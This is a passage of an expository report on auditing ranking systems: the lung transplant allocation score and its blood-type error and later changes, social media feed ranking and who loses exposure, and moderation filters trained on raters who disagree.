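The drop of 32 transplants understates the loss to type O patients. Their share of all transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent, which implies that the total rose from about 670 to 780. At their old share, they would have received about 357 of the larger total, 81 more than they did. They made up around half of the waiting list throughout.

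Type O patients lost lungs to patients who could also accept lungs from donors of other blood types. The share of lungs from type O donors that went to type O patients fell from 86.3 per cent before the change to 67.5 per cent afterwards. A type A patient could now receive a type O lung ahead of a type O patient with a lower score, even though the type O patient could accept only type O lungs.

Type O patients also waited longer and were sicker by the time they received a transplant. Their urgency did not differ significantly from that of other patients when they joined the list, so the difference developed while they waited. SRTR staff found the missing check when they investigated why the real numbers disagreed with the forecast. Valapour, Lehr and colleagues (2022) had already published the simulation in a journal as *Expected effect of the lung Composite Allocation Score system*, and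 a correction followed in 2024.

### The repair

The committee could have raised the weight on blood type, but on the original curve type O patients would have needed a weight of about 55 out of 100 to receive 5 points. It changed the curve instead. The new version treats type O as the top of the scale and rises less steeply:

| Blood type | Donors the patient can accept | Points from March 2023 | Points from September 2023 |
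|---|---|---|---|
| O | 50% | 0.455 | 5.000 |
| B | 62% | 0.244 | 2.238 |
| A | 86% | 0.046 | 0.303 |
| AB | 100% | 0 | 0 |

Committee leaders had considered 11 options. A team associated with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested them on an older version of the simulator, with the blood type check corrected, because waiting for a newer version would have delayed the repair. SRTR also replayed real match runs from March to July 2023, assuming that a hospital would accept each lung at the same position on the reordered list as on the original. Both methods indicated that type O patients would be less sick when they got their transplants.

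The committee used distance to decide between some of the options. A straight-line scale would also have given type O patients 5 points, and would have given type B patients 3.8 instead of 2.2, but its estimated median distance was 467 nautical miles, compared with 409 for the version the committee chose. The committee also rejected a plan to set the points from type O patients' current urgency, because it would have had to keep revising the points.

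The repair took effect on 27 September 2023, after two weeks of public comment. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that type O patients received 11.6 per cent more transplants in the next three months. The median distance rose from 379 to 417 nautical miles.

### Who gave up the lungs

*Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) compared periods of about six and a half months before and after the repair, each with about 2,800 adult candidates. It adjusted for urgency, expected survival after a transplant, height, antibodies and hospital. Before the repair, type O patients received transplants at 0.40 times the rate of comparable type A patients. After the repair, their rate rose to 0.52 times the pre-repair type A rate, an increase of 29 per cent (95 per cent interval, 13 to 47 per cent).

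They then ran a policy counterfactual, asking what would have happened if the repaired score had been in force from the start. They applied the second period's transplant rates to the 2,803 patients from the first period, so that each patient's chances reflected the new priorities. Because the supply of donors had also changed, they multiplied all the rates by a constant that kept the total number of transplants the same.

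| Blood type | Patients | Transplants, original → repaired score | Share with a transplant | Deaths, original → repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1,371 | 696.3 → 754.1 | 51% → 55% | 62.7 → 58.1 |
| A | 1,023 | 727.6 → 679.1 | 71% → 66% | 30.8 → 34.9 |
| B | 319 | 227.6 → 218.1 | 71% → 68% | 9.0 → 9.7 |
| AB | 90 | 73.2 → 73.4 | 81% → 82% | 2.0 → 2.0 |
| All | 2,803 | 1,724.7 → 1,724.7 | 62% → 62% | 104.5 → 104.6 |

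The deaths include patients who became too ill for a transplant. Total deaths are almost the same, although the method did not require this. Type O patients have about 58 more transplants and between four and five fewer deaths, while type A patients have about 48 fewer transplants and four more deaths. Counting only total deaths would have made the repair appear to achieve nothing.

The repair can still be defended, because type A patients had better access before it and still do. But those four deaths fall on people who did nothing to cause the original mistake, and the published totals do not show who they would be. The totals also show only the net change. With 71 per cent of type A patients receiving transplants under the old score and 66 per cent under the new one, anywhere from 5 to 34 per cent of them could have lost a transplant they would otherwise have received.

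Lyden and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. It assumes that only the repair changed the patients' relative chances, although more type O donors became available from February 2024. They repeated the main comparison using only the first four months of each period, before that increase, and found essentially the same effect. The shift in deaths also depends on a model in which blood type affects survival only through the chance of a transplant.

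The repair also reduced tall patients' advantage over short ones in getting lungs, although it left the points for height unchanged. Before the repair, a candidate 175 cm tall received a transplant at 1.65 times the rate of one 160 cm tall. Afterwards, the ratio was 1.42.

How much type O patients gained also depends on the baseline. Lyden and colleagues cite OPTN's one-year figures, which do not adjust for differences between patients. Type O patients' transplant rate fell by about 15 per cent when the new score was introduced and rose by about 20 per cent after the repair, returning to roughly its level under the old zones. Their death rate on the waiting list fell by about 32 per cent when the score was introduced and stayed at that lower level. So the score was probably getting lungs to the most urgent type O patients sooner, even while it lowered the transplant rate for the group as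 a whole. The forecast of fewer deaths was much more accurate than the forecast about blood type.

A February 2026 review, *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, finds that the score appears to have improved access for short candidates and women, but that type O and highly sensitised patients remain at a disadvantage. In October 2025 the committee was planning to adjust the blood type points again, and within weeks it was working on a different problem. In the simulations described in the OPTN (2025) summary of its 14 October meeting, giving blood type more weight left total deaths and the median distance stable.

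### The emergency change of 2026

The organisations that recover organs sometimes skip down the ranking to place a lung quickly, which the network calls allocation out of sequence. The Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, had found that this became more common after the 2023 reform. Its representatives told the committee that about 15 per cent of lungs had been allocated out of sequence in 2024, and that the practice, across all organs, had affected some 90 per cent of patients on the waiting list.

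HRSA's concern matters for an audit because a comparison of two written rules will not show when a patient who ranks first is skipped. If a simpler ranking meant that fewer people were skipped, some patients could fall in the ranking and still receive more actual offers. One committee member asked for data on whether being skipped raised a patient's risk of dying, to weigh that risk against the risks of the new policy.

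The proposed remedy was to give nearby patients more priority, so that fewer distant hospitals would appear near the top of each list. The OPTN (2025) summary of the committee's 17 November meeting describes three ways to do this. In the version that later became policy, efficiency counts for 15 per cent and patients lose efficiency points more steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. In simulation, this version shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the median number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. Deaths rose slightly, within the margin of error, and the transplant rate for type O patients hardly changed. Children and the shortest candidates did slightly worse.

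Twelve committee members voted to change nothing until they had watched the trend for longer, because out-of-sequence placements had already begun to fall. They then voted on which version they would choose if they had to, and nine picked the 15 per cent version while three abstained. The OPTN (2025) summary of the Board meeting three days later reports only the second vote, though it notes that the whole committee was uncomfortable with changing the system at that point. The Board adopted the 15 per cent version as an emergency action by 30 votes to 2, and it took effect on 7 May 2026.

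OPTN's *Changes to the Lung Composite Allocation Score (CAS) Now in Effect* lists the official reasons for the change as shorter travel, simpler logistics and better compliance with the ranking. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the new weights and acknowledges that the change will not completely end out-of-sequence allocation.

| Consideration | Weight from 2023 | Weight from May 2026 |
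|---|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Antibodies | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.89 |
| Past living donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Type O patients lose only 0.28 points, but each of their points now makes up for less distance. Suppose Ana has type O blood and Ben has type A, they are otherwise equal, and a type O lung becomes available close to Ben. Ben gets all the efficiency points and Ana, who is further away, gets 60 per cent of them. Under the 2023 weights, Ana has 5 + 6 = 11 points from blood type and distance, and Ben has 0.30 + 10 = 10.30, so the lung goes to Ana. Under the 2026 weights, she has 4.72 + 9 = 13.72 and he has 0.29 + 15 = 15.29, so it goes to Ben. The steeper distance scale can widen the gap, but only when the patient is far enough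 away for it to apply.

Patients who can accept few donors are the most likely to need a lung from far away. This applies to type O patients and even more to highly sensitised patients, who have many antibodies that make a donor hard to find. The Hermansky-Pudlak Syndrome Network, which represents people with a rare genetic disease that scars the lungs, gave an example in a comment. The disease also causes severe bleeding, which is often treated with platelet transfusions, and these can produce such antibodies. Vikram Pattanayak, who directs a tissue-typing laboratory, told the OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* consultation that he could find no modelling of how the change would affect highly sensitised patients.

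### Donor supply and deaths

Two weeks after the change took effect, the journal *CHEST* published a study of it by Valapour and colleagues. Fourteen directors of lung transplant programmes in California and Washington summarise its findings in a comment to OPTN. West Coast programmes already had about 30 per cent fewer donors available than those in the Midwest, after adjustment. The new parameters reduced availability in every region and more than doubled the gap between the best- and worst-placed programmes.

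These results seem to conflict with the 2021 simulation, in which raising efficiency from 10 to 15 per cent increased deaths only from 260 to 269 with the 1:1 ratio, and from 231 to 236 with 2:1. Wey and colleagues treat results as similar when their ranges overlap, as these do. A reader of that report could reasonably have concluded that the extra 5 per cent would barely affect deaths.

The 2021 figures are a poor guide to the 2026 change, however. In that simulation, type O patients could take any lung, so they had less need of distant donors, and the program would have understated the harm to them from a heavier penalty on distance. The extra 5 points also came entirely from the two survival criteria in 2021, whereas the Board took them from everything except efficiency. The distance scale was different too, and type O patients then received 0.455 points for their blood type instead of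 5.

The simulation from November 2025 is a fairer comparison, and it showed only a slight rise in deaths, which is compatible with the *CHEST* results. When each hospital draws on a smaller area, it can reach fewer donors but competes with fewer distant hospitals for them, and the total number of donated lungs stays the same. National figures for a group also may not show losses within it. If a type O patient in Seattle loses a lung to a type O patient in Chicago, the transplant rate for type O patients does not change. The *CHEST* study is therefore evidence that the change makes access more unequal between regions, but the effect on survival remains uncertain.

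### Objections and support

The fourteen directors have asked the network to revoke the change. One of them, Erika Lease, presented the original proposal in 2021. They argue that the change makes survival depend on where people live, which the 2023 reform was supposed to reduce. They have an interest in the outcome because their programmes stand to lose most, but their complaint fits HRSA's own evidence. HRSA's representative told the committee that compliance had fallen mainly in the Northeast and Midwest, where the reform had changed allocation most, and not in the West. If the *CHEST* study is right, the change does the most harm in the West, which contributed little to the problem.

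The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) also questions the need for it, pointing out that out-of-sequence placements had returned to their earlier level before the Board voted. It adds that these placements had also risen for livers and kidneys when those organs began to travel further, though neither organ had a composite score. This is a good objection to blaming the score, but a weaker one to blaming distance, since all three organs were being shared more widely.

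Patient groups object mainly to the procedure. In a letter of 24 February, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) asked how the Board could proceed without the usual public comment and against its committee's advice. Many later comments repeat wording from a template on the foundation's *Protect the Future of Lung Transplantation* (2026) page, so their number is weak evidence of how many people reached the same view independently. LifeLink of Florida, which recovers organs, supports the aim of reducing out-of-sequence placements but wants the Board to explain why it departed from the committee's recommendation.

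Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution and commented in a personal capacity, criticised the change, then partly reversed that view. Sinha argues that a score dominated by urgency encourages hospitals to list patients at the point of extreme illness and keep them there, while people who come forward earlier wait until they deteriorate. Giving distance more weight could weaken that incentive and save more years of life in the long run, even if deaths on the waiting list rise at first. No simulation of the change has tested this, because the simulators hold hospitals' listing decisions fixed. Sinha is still worried about type O patients, and suggests taking any further efficiency points from the priority for children.

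HRSA's representative expected useful data within about two months of a change. That may be long enough to measure distance or compliance, but not deaths. After the 2023 repair, 97 adult candidates died or became too ill for a transplant in 201 days, or about 29 in two months. A 10 per cent rise would add three, but a count of that size typically varies by five through chance alone. SRTR's representative warned that the first sign of reduced access may be that patients are sicker when they receive a transplant. The harm to type O patients became visible this way in 2023, after only three months.

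Public comment closed on 3 July 2026. Under the Board's resolution, the change expires in May 2027, twelve months after it took effect, unless the Board adopts, amends or replaces it first.

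## Auditing a ranked social media feed

A change in a social media feed's ranking weights can hurt the readers who see the posts or the authors who write them. Researchers have measured the effects on readers in some detail but have hardly measured the effects on authors.

### How a feed scores posts

When a user opens the app, the platform gathers candidate posts, called the *inventory*, scores each one and shows the highest first. On most platforms the score depends mainly on engagement. A model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to like, repost or reply to each post, and the platform adds up the predictions:

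E_i = Σ_k c_k × P_ik.

Here P_ik is the predicted probability of action k on post i, and c_k is the weight on that action. Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of action in April 2023, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025). A predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*).

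Suppose a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 27:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Engagement score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A friend describes volunteering | 20% | 0.5% | 0.335 |
| A politician the reader dislikes praises tradition | 2% | 3% | 0.830 |

The politician's post comes first, although the reader is ten times as likely to like the friend's.

Some researchers score posts by the values they express instead. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, and Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Alexandria*, both use

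V_i = Σ_v w_v × r_iv.

A language model rates how strongly post i expresses value v (r_iv), and the reader sets a weight for that value (w_v) from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more). Suppose the friend's post rates 4 for caring and the politician's rates 3 for tradition. For a reader with weights of 1 on caring and −0.5 on tradition, the posts score 4 × 1 = 4 and 3 × −0.5 = −1.5. For a reader who cares only about tradition (a weight of 1), they score 0 and 3.

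A platform could also add values to engagement, ranking by E_i + λV_i. For the first reader, the friend's post ranks above the politician's only if λ is above 0.09. Below that, the reader's settings don't affect the order of these two posts, so an auditor has to recover λ as well as the value weights.

### A measure for readers and one for authors

For readers, the auditor can ask whether they want to see each post, record the answer p_ui as 1 for yes, 0 for indifferent and −1 for no, and average it over the n posts in reader u's feed:

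R_u = (1/n) Σ_{i in feed u} p_ui.

For authors, the natural measure is exposure, summed over all readers:

A_a = Σ_u Σ_{i in feed u, written by a} 1 / log₂(position + 1).

The discount gives later posts less weight because fewer people scroll down to them. First place counts as 1, second as 0.63 and tenth as 0.29. As with any creator measure, the auditor should also count how many different readers each author reaches.

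If everyone reads as many posts as before, total exposure is fixed, so whatever one author gains, others lose. Average exposure per author therefore stays the same, even if a new ranking shows many authors' posts to far fewer readers. A better ranking could help every reader, because readers don't compete for a fixed total.

Whether a change of ranking counts as a gain or a loss for a reader can depend on which question the audit uses to measure its effect. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually want with ones based on what they would ideally want. The paper illustrates the results with a reader who is tempted by a sensational opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed reporting. She would be more likely to choose the opinion piece and would enjoy it more, but she would feel that her time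 was less well spent and would be less willing to pay for the service.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users and collected 1,730 pairs of feeds, since some people took part more than once. Each pair consisted of the first ten tweets the engagement algorithm would have shown the user and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one and what emotions it expressed. If a tweet was political, they also said which side it favoured and whether it was hostile to the other side.

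The researchers also built a third feed that nobody had ever used. From each person's 20 or so tweets, they took the ten the person most wanted to see, breaking ties at random. A variant took half a point off any tweet hostile to one political side. Because the ratings were 1, 0 or −1, a hostile tweet ranked below other tweets the person wanted equally but still above any the person wanted less, much as the kidney exchange used its scores only to break ties.

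The table gives each feed's difference from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Engagement | Stated preference | Stated preference, hostile tweets last in ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 | −0.06 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other side | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.25 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | +0.05 |
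| Reader wants such tweets (all) | +0.06 | +1.11 | +1.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political) | −0.18 | +0.79 | +0.81 |

The engagement algorithm did slightly better than the chronological feed on tweets overall but worse on political ones. Readers did not want 22 per cent of the political tweets the algorithm chose, compared with 16 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Across all tweets, the unwanted share was 13 per cent in both feeds, so an auditor who looked only at the total would have missed the difference on political tweets.

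The large gains in the last two rows for the stated-preference feeds prove little, because the researchers chose the tweets using the same answers that the rows measure. A real platform would have to predict those answers and would do worse. The fall in hostility is better evidence, because the researchers did not use hostility to choose tweets for the plain stated-preference feed. That feed was less hostile than the engagement feed but slightly more hostile than the chronological feed.

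Readers mostly screened out hostility towards their own side. About 34 per cent of the political tweets in the engagement feed were hostile to the side the reader opposed, compared with 33 per cent in the stated-preference feed. The stated-preference feed was less partisan almost entirely because it had fewer tweets from the other side. Ranking by what people say they want may therefore reinforce the views they already hold, and authors on the other side lose exposure. The variant cut the share of political tweets hostile to the opposed side from 34 per cent to 17 without showing readers more from their own side. Milli and colleagues add that their pool of tweets was small and that the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. If the pool had included more civil posts from the other side, readers might have accepted them.

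These are averages, and there are too few ratings per reader to identify which individuals lost. Judging by how much the ratings vary, the change in one person's average over ten tweets per feed has a standard error of about 0.3, while the average change between the engagement and chronological feeds was about 0.02. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take roughly 350 ratings per feed from each reader, so in practice an auditor has to compare groups of readers.

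### Which authors lost on Twitter

Milli and colleagues also counted how often each account appeared in the two feeds. They present these counts as a supplementary description rather than a test, but they are the closest these studies come to an audit of authors.

| Account | Tweets in chronological feeds | Tweets in engagement feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | 151 | 1,387 |
| US president | 206 | 295 |
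| New York Times | 529 | 135 |
| CNN | 365 | 119 |
| Fox News | 266 | 68 |
| Associated Press | 251 | 37 |
| Reuters | 532 | 14 |

Reuters lost 97 per cent of its places. Musk, who owned the platform, took about 8 per cent of all places in the engagement feeds. During the study, the newsletter Platformer alleged that Twitter had added code to boost his tweets, which he denied. An auditor who collects real feeds can see the effect of such a boost without knowing its cause, but would miss it by rebuilding the ranking from published weights.

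The list of biggest losers is incomplete. It omits a shopping-deals account that appeared 407 times in the chronological feeds but too rarely in the engagement feeds to make their top 25. That drop should put the account near the top of the list.

The news outlets' losses also depend heavily on the baseline, because a chronological feed rewards frequent posting. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts, and one of them posts 99 times a day while the others post once. The busy account fills half of the chronological feed. If an algorithm gives it 5 per cent of the feed, it loses 45 percentage points against that baseline, but gains 4 points against a feed that shows one post from each account. The auditor should run both baselines, because the chronological one alone makes any limit on frequent posters look like a penalty on news.

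Other details suggest that the algorithm did more than limit frequent posting. Tweets averaged 0.40 links in the chronological feeds and 0.11 in the engagement feeds, which is bad for authors who want readers to click through to an article. The median author had fewer followers in the engagement feeds (about 93,000, against 140,000), but the median tweet had more likes (744, against 39), so smaller accounts could get in if their tweets were already popular.

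### Whether the algorithm amplifies what readers value

People may want to see posts whose values they don't share. Epstein and colleagues studied values among 715 US users of X in September and October 2024, with a sample that matched national quotas on ethnicity, gender and party. Participants filled in a questionnaire based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which include caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. A browser extension collected posts from the accounts they followed and recorded which of those posts the algorithm promoted to the "For You" feed. A language model labelled the values in each post, using a method from *Whose Values?* (2025) that allows for people seeing different values in the same post.

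The researchers then compared how each person ranked the values with how strongly the algorithm promoted them. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if one reverses the other. Suppose a person ranks caring first, followed by tolerance, pleasure, tradition and power, while the algorithm promotes tradition most, followed by pleasure, power, tolerance and caring. The squared differences in rank add up to 34, and the correlation is 1 − 6 × 34 / (5 × 24) = −0.70.

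| Compared with the person's own values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | No difference by party | No difference by party |
| What the algorithm amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What people thought it amplified | Not given | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts the person liked | Not given | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the person reposted | Not given | 0.408 | 0.284 |
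| Posts the person replied to | Not given | −0.070 | 0.056 |

A correlation of −0.150 is small. It means roughly that, given two values, the algorithm favours the one the reader ranks higher about 45 per cent of the time. The figure is about 42 per cent for Democrats and close to half for Republicans. In a replication, the correlation was −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans.

These figures describe what the algorithm did to posts from followed accounts, which already matched readers' values fairly well. A "For You" feed can therefore still lean towards its reader's values overall, though less than the followed accounts do. The figures leave out posts from accounts the reader did not follow, which made up 43 per cent of the tweets in the engagement feed in Milli and colleagues' data.

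The algorithm promoted rule conformity, societal security and tradition most, and demoted caring and dependability. People on the right tend to rank tradition and conformity higher than people on the left do, so some of the gap between the parties could appear even if the algorithm treated everyone's feed the same way. Democrats would still be disadvantaged, but adjusting the algorithm for each user's party would be the wrong remedy.

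Epstein and colleagues suggest another mechanism, in which Democrats reply to posts they object to, the algorithm treats a reply as a strong sign of interest, and it then shows them more such posts. This fits the pattern in the table, but the evidence on replies is thin. The study had 961 value-labelled engagements from 149 people, and replies made up 6.8 per cent of engagement, which suggests about 65 replies. The researchers say the mechanism needs a causal test. Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes much further, reporting that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they like. The likes and reposts in the study indicate the opposite.

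X may also have changed its algorithm since the study. Nikita Bier, its former head of product, said in response to the study that the algorithm no longer favours replies in general. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that X had multiplied the weight on predicted replies to friends' posts by 15 and that this had cut "ragebait" by an order of magnitude, but gave no data. If Bier is right, readers may have gained, but friends' posts now take places in the feed that used to go to other authors.

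### Feeds ranked by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues let readers control how much each of Schwartz's 19 values counted in ranking their feeds. In the first experiment, 141 X users saw two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and the other ranked by a value they held strongly. They identified which was which 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Accuracy was 90 per cent for caring but no better than chance for "interpersonal conformity", or not upsetting people. In a second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. When tested afterwards, those who had moved one slider recognised their feed 73 per cent of the time, and those who had moved several recognised it 62 per cent of the time.

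These results show that the weights have a visible effect, but not that readers are better off, because someone can recognise a feed without preferring it. The weights people chose with the sliders were positively but loosely related to their personal values, with an average correlation of 0.39. This affects how to interpret the study of amplified values, because a feed that departs from someone's values may depart much less from what that person wants to read.

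Alexandria, a browser extension, has a longer menu of 78 values. To make it, Kolluri and colleagues collected 145 values from six published lists, dropped those a single post can't express, and merged those that tended to occur together. Of 12 people who tried both the full menu and a single list, 10 preferred the full menu. Another 257 people used one or the other for ten minutes.

In that experiment, people's slider settings depended on which values the menu offered, which is a problem for anyone who treats the settings as a person's values. The average weight on equality was 0.50 among people with only one list to choose from and 0.07 among those with the full menu, perhaps because the second group used related values such as tolerance instead. Both groups were random samples of the same population, so the difference comes from the menu. An author who writes about equality could therefore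 lose exposure because a designer added more sliders, even if no reader's opinions changed.

Neither paper reports how much exposure the people who wrote the posts gained or lost, but some of the figures suggest that the losses could be large. In the 188 feeds that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues analysed from people who could move every slider, the order of posts was almost unrelated to X's order (an average Kendall's tau of 0.06). Each feed showed 20 posts from a pool of about 210. If the two orders were completely unrelated, only about two of X's top 20 posts would stay in the new top 20, and the people who wrote the other 18 would lose their places.

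The same data provide some evidence of who those authors are. All four broad groups of values became more prominent in the re-ranked feeds, so the posts that dropped out must have expressed less of these values in total. A post that expresses no values scores zero, however useful it is, and ranks below any post with a positive score. People who post football results or train times could lose most of their readers under this formula, even if no reader asked to see fewer of these posts.

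### How to count the authors who lose

Both systems already collect most of what such an audit needs.

1. **Save the posts before any ranking, with their authors.** Both extensions re-rank what X's algorithm has already selected, so an author whom X had filtered out can't appear under either rule. The auditor should add posts from followed accounts, as Epstein and colleagues did, and weight the sample of readers to match the platform's users.

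2. **Label each post once and use the same labels throughout.** A language model may rate a post differently on a second try, and the auditor could mistake that difference for an effect of the weights. For the same reason, both rankings need the platform's other rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post on X's published code, describes a penalty that limits repeated posts by one author. Leaving it out of one ranking would make frequent posters seem to gain or lose because of the value weights.

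3. **Rank the same posts under the baseline and under each reader's weights, then compute the change in A_a.** When readers set their own weights, no single list of weights demotes an author. In Alexandria's full-menu group, about four in ten people turned down "adherence to norms", and an author who writes about good manners would lose a little exposure in each of their feeds. The auditor has to add these losses up over all readers to see them.

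4. **Report groups of authors as well as individuals.** An author who appears in one feed in 10,000 has only a 16 per cent chance of appearing at all in a sample of 1,730. Useful groups include authors with few followers, those who write in a particular language or dialect, those on each political side, and those whose posts seldom express any value.

5. **Check the labels for each group.** On a scale from 0 to 6, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' model was off by 0.95 on average from the consensus of human labellers, slightly less than a typical human labeller was. Alexandria's model correctly judged whether a value was present 81 per cent of the time, but only 69 per cent for the worst of the 12 values tested. Random errors mostly add noise. If the model regularly overlooks caring in one dialect, however, authors who write in that dialect lose exposure among the readers who most want posts like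 theirs.

6. **Put the two sides together.** For each group of authors that lost, the auditor can look up how readers rated the posts that disappeared. Losing posts that readers did not want is a different finding from losing posts they wanted but that the labels missed.

Suppose a test on four readers, with five places each, gives these results (ignoring position):

| Authors | Places in the engagement feed | Places in the value-ranked feed | Share of the engagement-feed posts that readers wanted |
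|---|---|---|---|
| Charities | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| Activists | 7 | 7 | 43% |
| Comedians | 6 | 4 | 50% |
| Local news | 5 | 1 | 80% |

Local news fell from five places to one, although readers wanted four of its five posts, so it lost at least three posts they wanted. Readers may still be happier overall, since charities gained six places, but the loss suggests a gap in the list of values rather than a choice by readers.

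### Why audits of the same feed can disagree

For *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), Wang, Huang and colleagues had 243 X users spend a week on the algorithmic feed and a week on the chronological one, in random order, in late 2023. They recorded more than 800,000 tweets. The algorithm showed people less news, but that news was less extreme, slightly more reliable and less likely to match their own politics. These results are more favourable to the algorithm than those of Milli and colleagues, who had found ten months earlier that it made the feed more partisan.

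Both can be right, because one audit measured news and the other measured tweets of every kind. Consider 100 posts from each feed:

| | Chronological | Algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| News stories | 20 | 8 |
| Extreme news stories | 5 (25% of news) | 1 (13% of news) |
| Partisan posts by activists | 10 | 20 |
| All extreme or partisan posts | 15 | 21 |

The news in a feed can become less extreme while the feed as a whole becomes more partisan. Something similar happened in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, where the algorithmic feed had 58 per cent fewer posts from traditional news outlets and 27 per cent more from activists. An auditor would have to report on the news and the whole feed separately to show both the improvement in the news and the increase in activist posts.

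Milli and colleagues found that right-leaning tweets made up 8 per cent of the political tweets that left-leaning readers saw in the chronological feed and 16 per cent in the engagement feed. For right-leaning readers, left-leaning tweets made up 21 per cent in both feeds. More contact with the other side can mean better-balanced news or more posts that make readers angry, and an auditor can't tell which from a measure of balance alone.

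Other differences between the studies may matter too. Milli and colleagues looked only at the first ten tweets, one to four times per person, while Wang and colleagues recorded everything that loaded in the browser over weeks. X could also have changed its algorithm in between. However, all three studies found that news outlets got less exposure under the algorithm than in a chronological feed.

### How exposure builds up

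Most of these comparisons hold the follower network fixed, but a ranking can also change whom people follow, as Gauthier and colleagues found. Authors with more exposure gain followers, which gives them more exposure. In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg simulated this process with 500 chatbots that could post, repost and follow one another, using profiles from an American election survey. A small elite soon received most of the attention, even though the simulation had no elaborate ranking algorithm.

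They then tried six changes to the platform. A chronological feed evened out attention the most but made extreme voices more prominent. A "bridging" algorithm, which promotes posts that appeal across political lines, weakened the link between partisanship and attention but made attention more unequal. An auditor's verdict on the chronological feed would therefore depend on whether they measured inequality or extremism.

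The tests of simulated twins showed that chatbots are poor substitutes for people, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a real platform. The mechanism is plausible even without the chatbot results. If local news drops four places in the ranking this week, it also gains fewer new followers and starts next week with a smaller share of the inventory. A replay of saved posts records only the drop in ranking. To estimate the later losses, the auditor can let the simulated readers follow new accounts at the rates seen in real data, or randomly assign some new users to each ranking and compare whom they follow a few months later.

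## Auditing moderation filters and chat models trained on raters who disagree

A moderation filter makes one decision about a post for everybody, whereas a feed can order posts differently for each reader. Developers usually train a chat model on one score per answer, whoever is asking. Filters and chat models both learn from raters who often disagree, and fitting a single label or score to those raters can discard the minority's judgement.

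### From 30 per cent to nothing

Suppose the same 30 per cent of raters always consider a certain kind of comment toxic, and the rest consider it harmless. A developer has five raters label each comment and keeps the majority's answer. Only about 16 per cent of these comments get the label "toxic", because that requires at least three of the five raters to come from the 30 per cent. A filter that learns from these labels estimates a 16 per cent chance that each new comment of this kind is toxic. If it removes only comments that score above 50 per cent, it removes none of them, even though nobody changed their mind or made a mistake.

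Keeping all five answers doesn't solve the problem. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model trained on individual answers still does best by predicting what the largest group would say. Here the filter would estimate 30 per cent instead of 16 and still remove nothing.

### Changing the judges and keeping the posts

To find out who loses, the auditor keeps the posts, the type of model and the cut-off for removal fixed, changes which raters' judgements count, and compares which posts are removed. Authors lose if the filter wrongly removes their posts, and the people a post attacks lose if the filter leaves it up. The number of removals isn't fixed, so changing the raters can help both groups or hurt both.

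Here is an invented result for 1,000 posts. The original filter is trained on all the raters' labels, and the new one gives more weight to raters from a group that is often the target of abuse.

| Kind of post | Posts | Removed by the original filter | Removed by the new filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the group using a reclaimed slur | 100 | 60 | 25 |
| Attacks on the group | 100 | 50 | 80 |
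| Heated political arguments | 200 | 30 | 45 |
| Everything else | 600 | 10 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 150 | 160 |

The total number of removals rises by only 10, but at least 80 decisions change. Authors in the group get 35 more posts through, and 30 fewer attacks stay up. The change disadvantages people who argue about politics, who lose 15 more posts.

Whether the filter was wrong to remove those 15 depends on who judges them, and the auditor can't use the filter's training labels because people disagree about those labels. One solution is to count the posts the filter removed that most people in the author's group would have kept, and the posts it left up that most people in the targeted group would have removed. These judgements should come from raters who didn't train either filter.

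The new judges may also simply be stricter. To separate strictness from a difference in priorities, the auditor can adjust the new filter's cut-off so that it removes 150 posts, as the original did, and then run the comparison again.

### What happened when moderators chose the judges

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) showed that filters trained on common datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap et al., 2022) found that raters with stronger racist beliefs were more likely to call this dialect toxic and less likely to call anti-Black language toxic. A filter trained on their ratings could therefore remove harmless posts in African American English and leave up posts that attack Black people.

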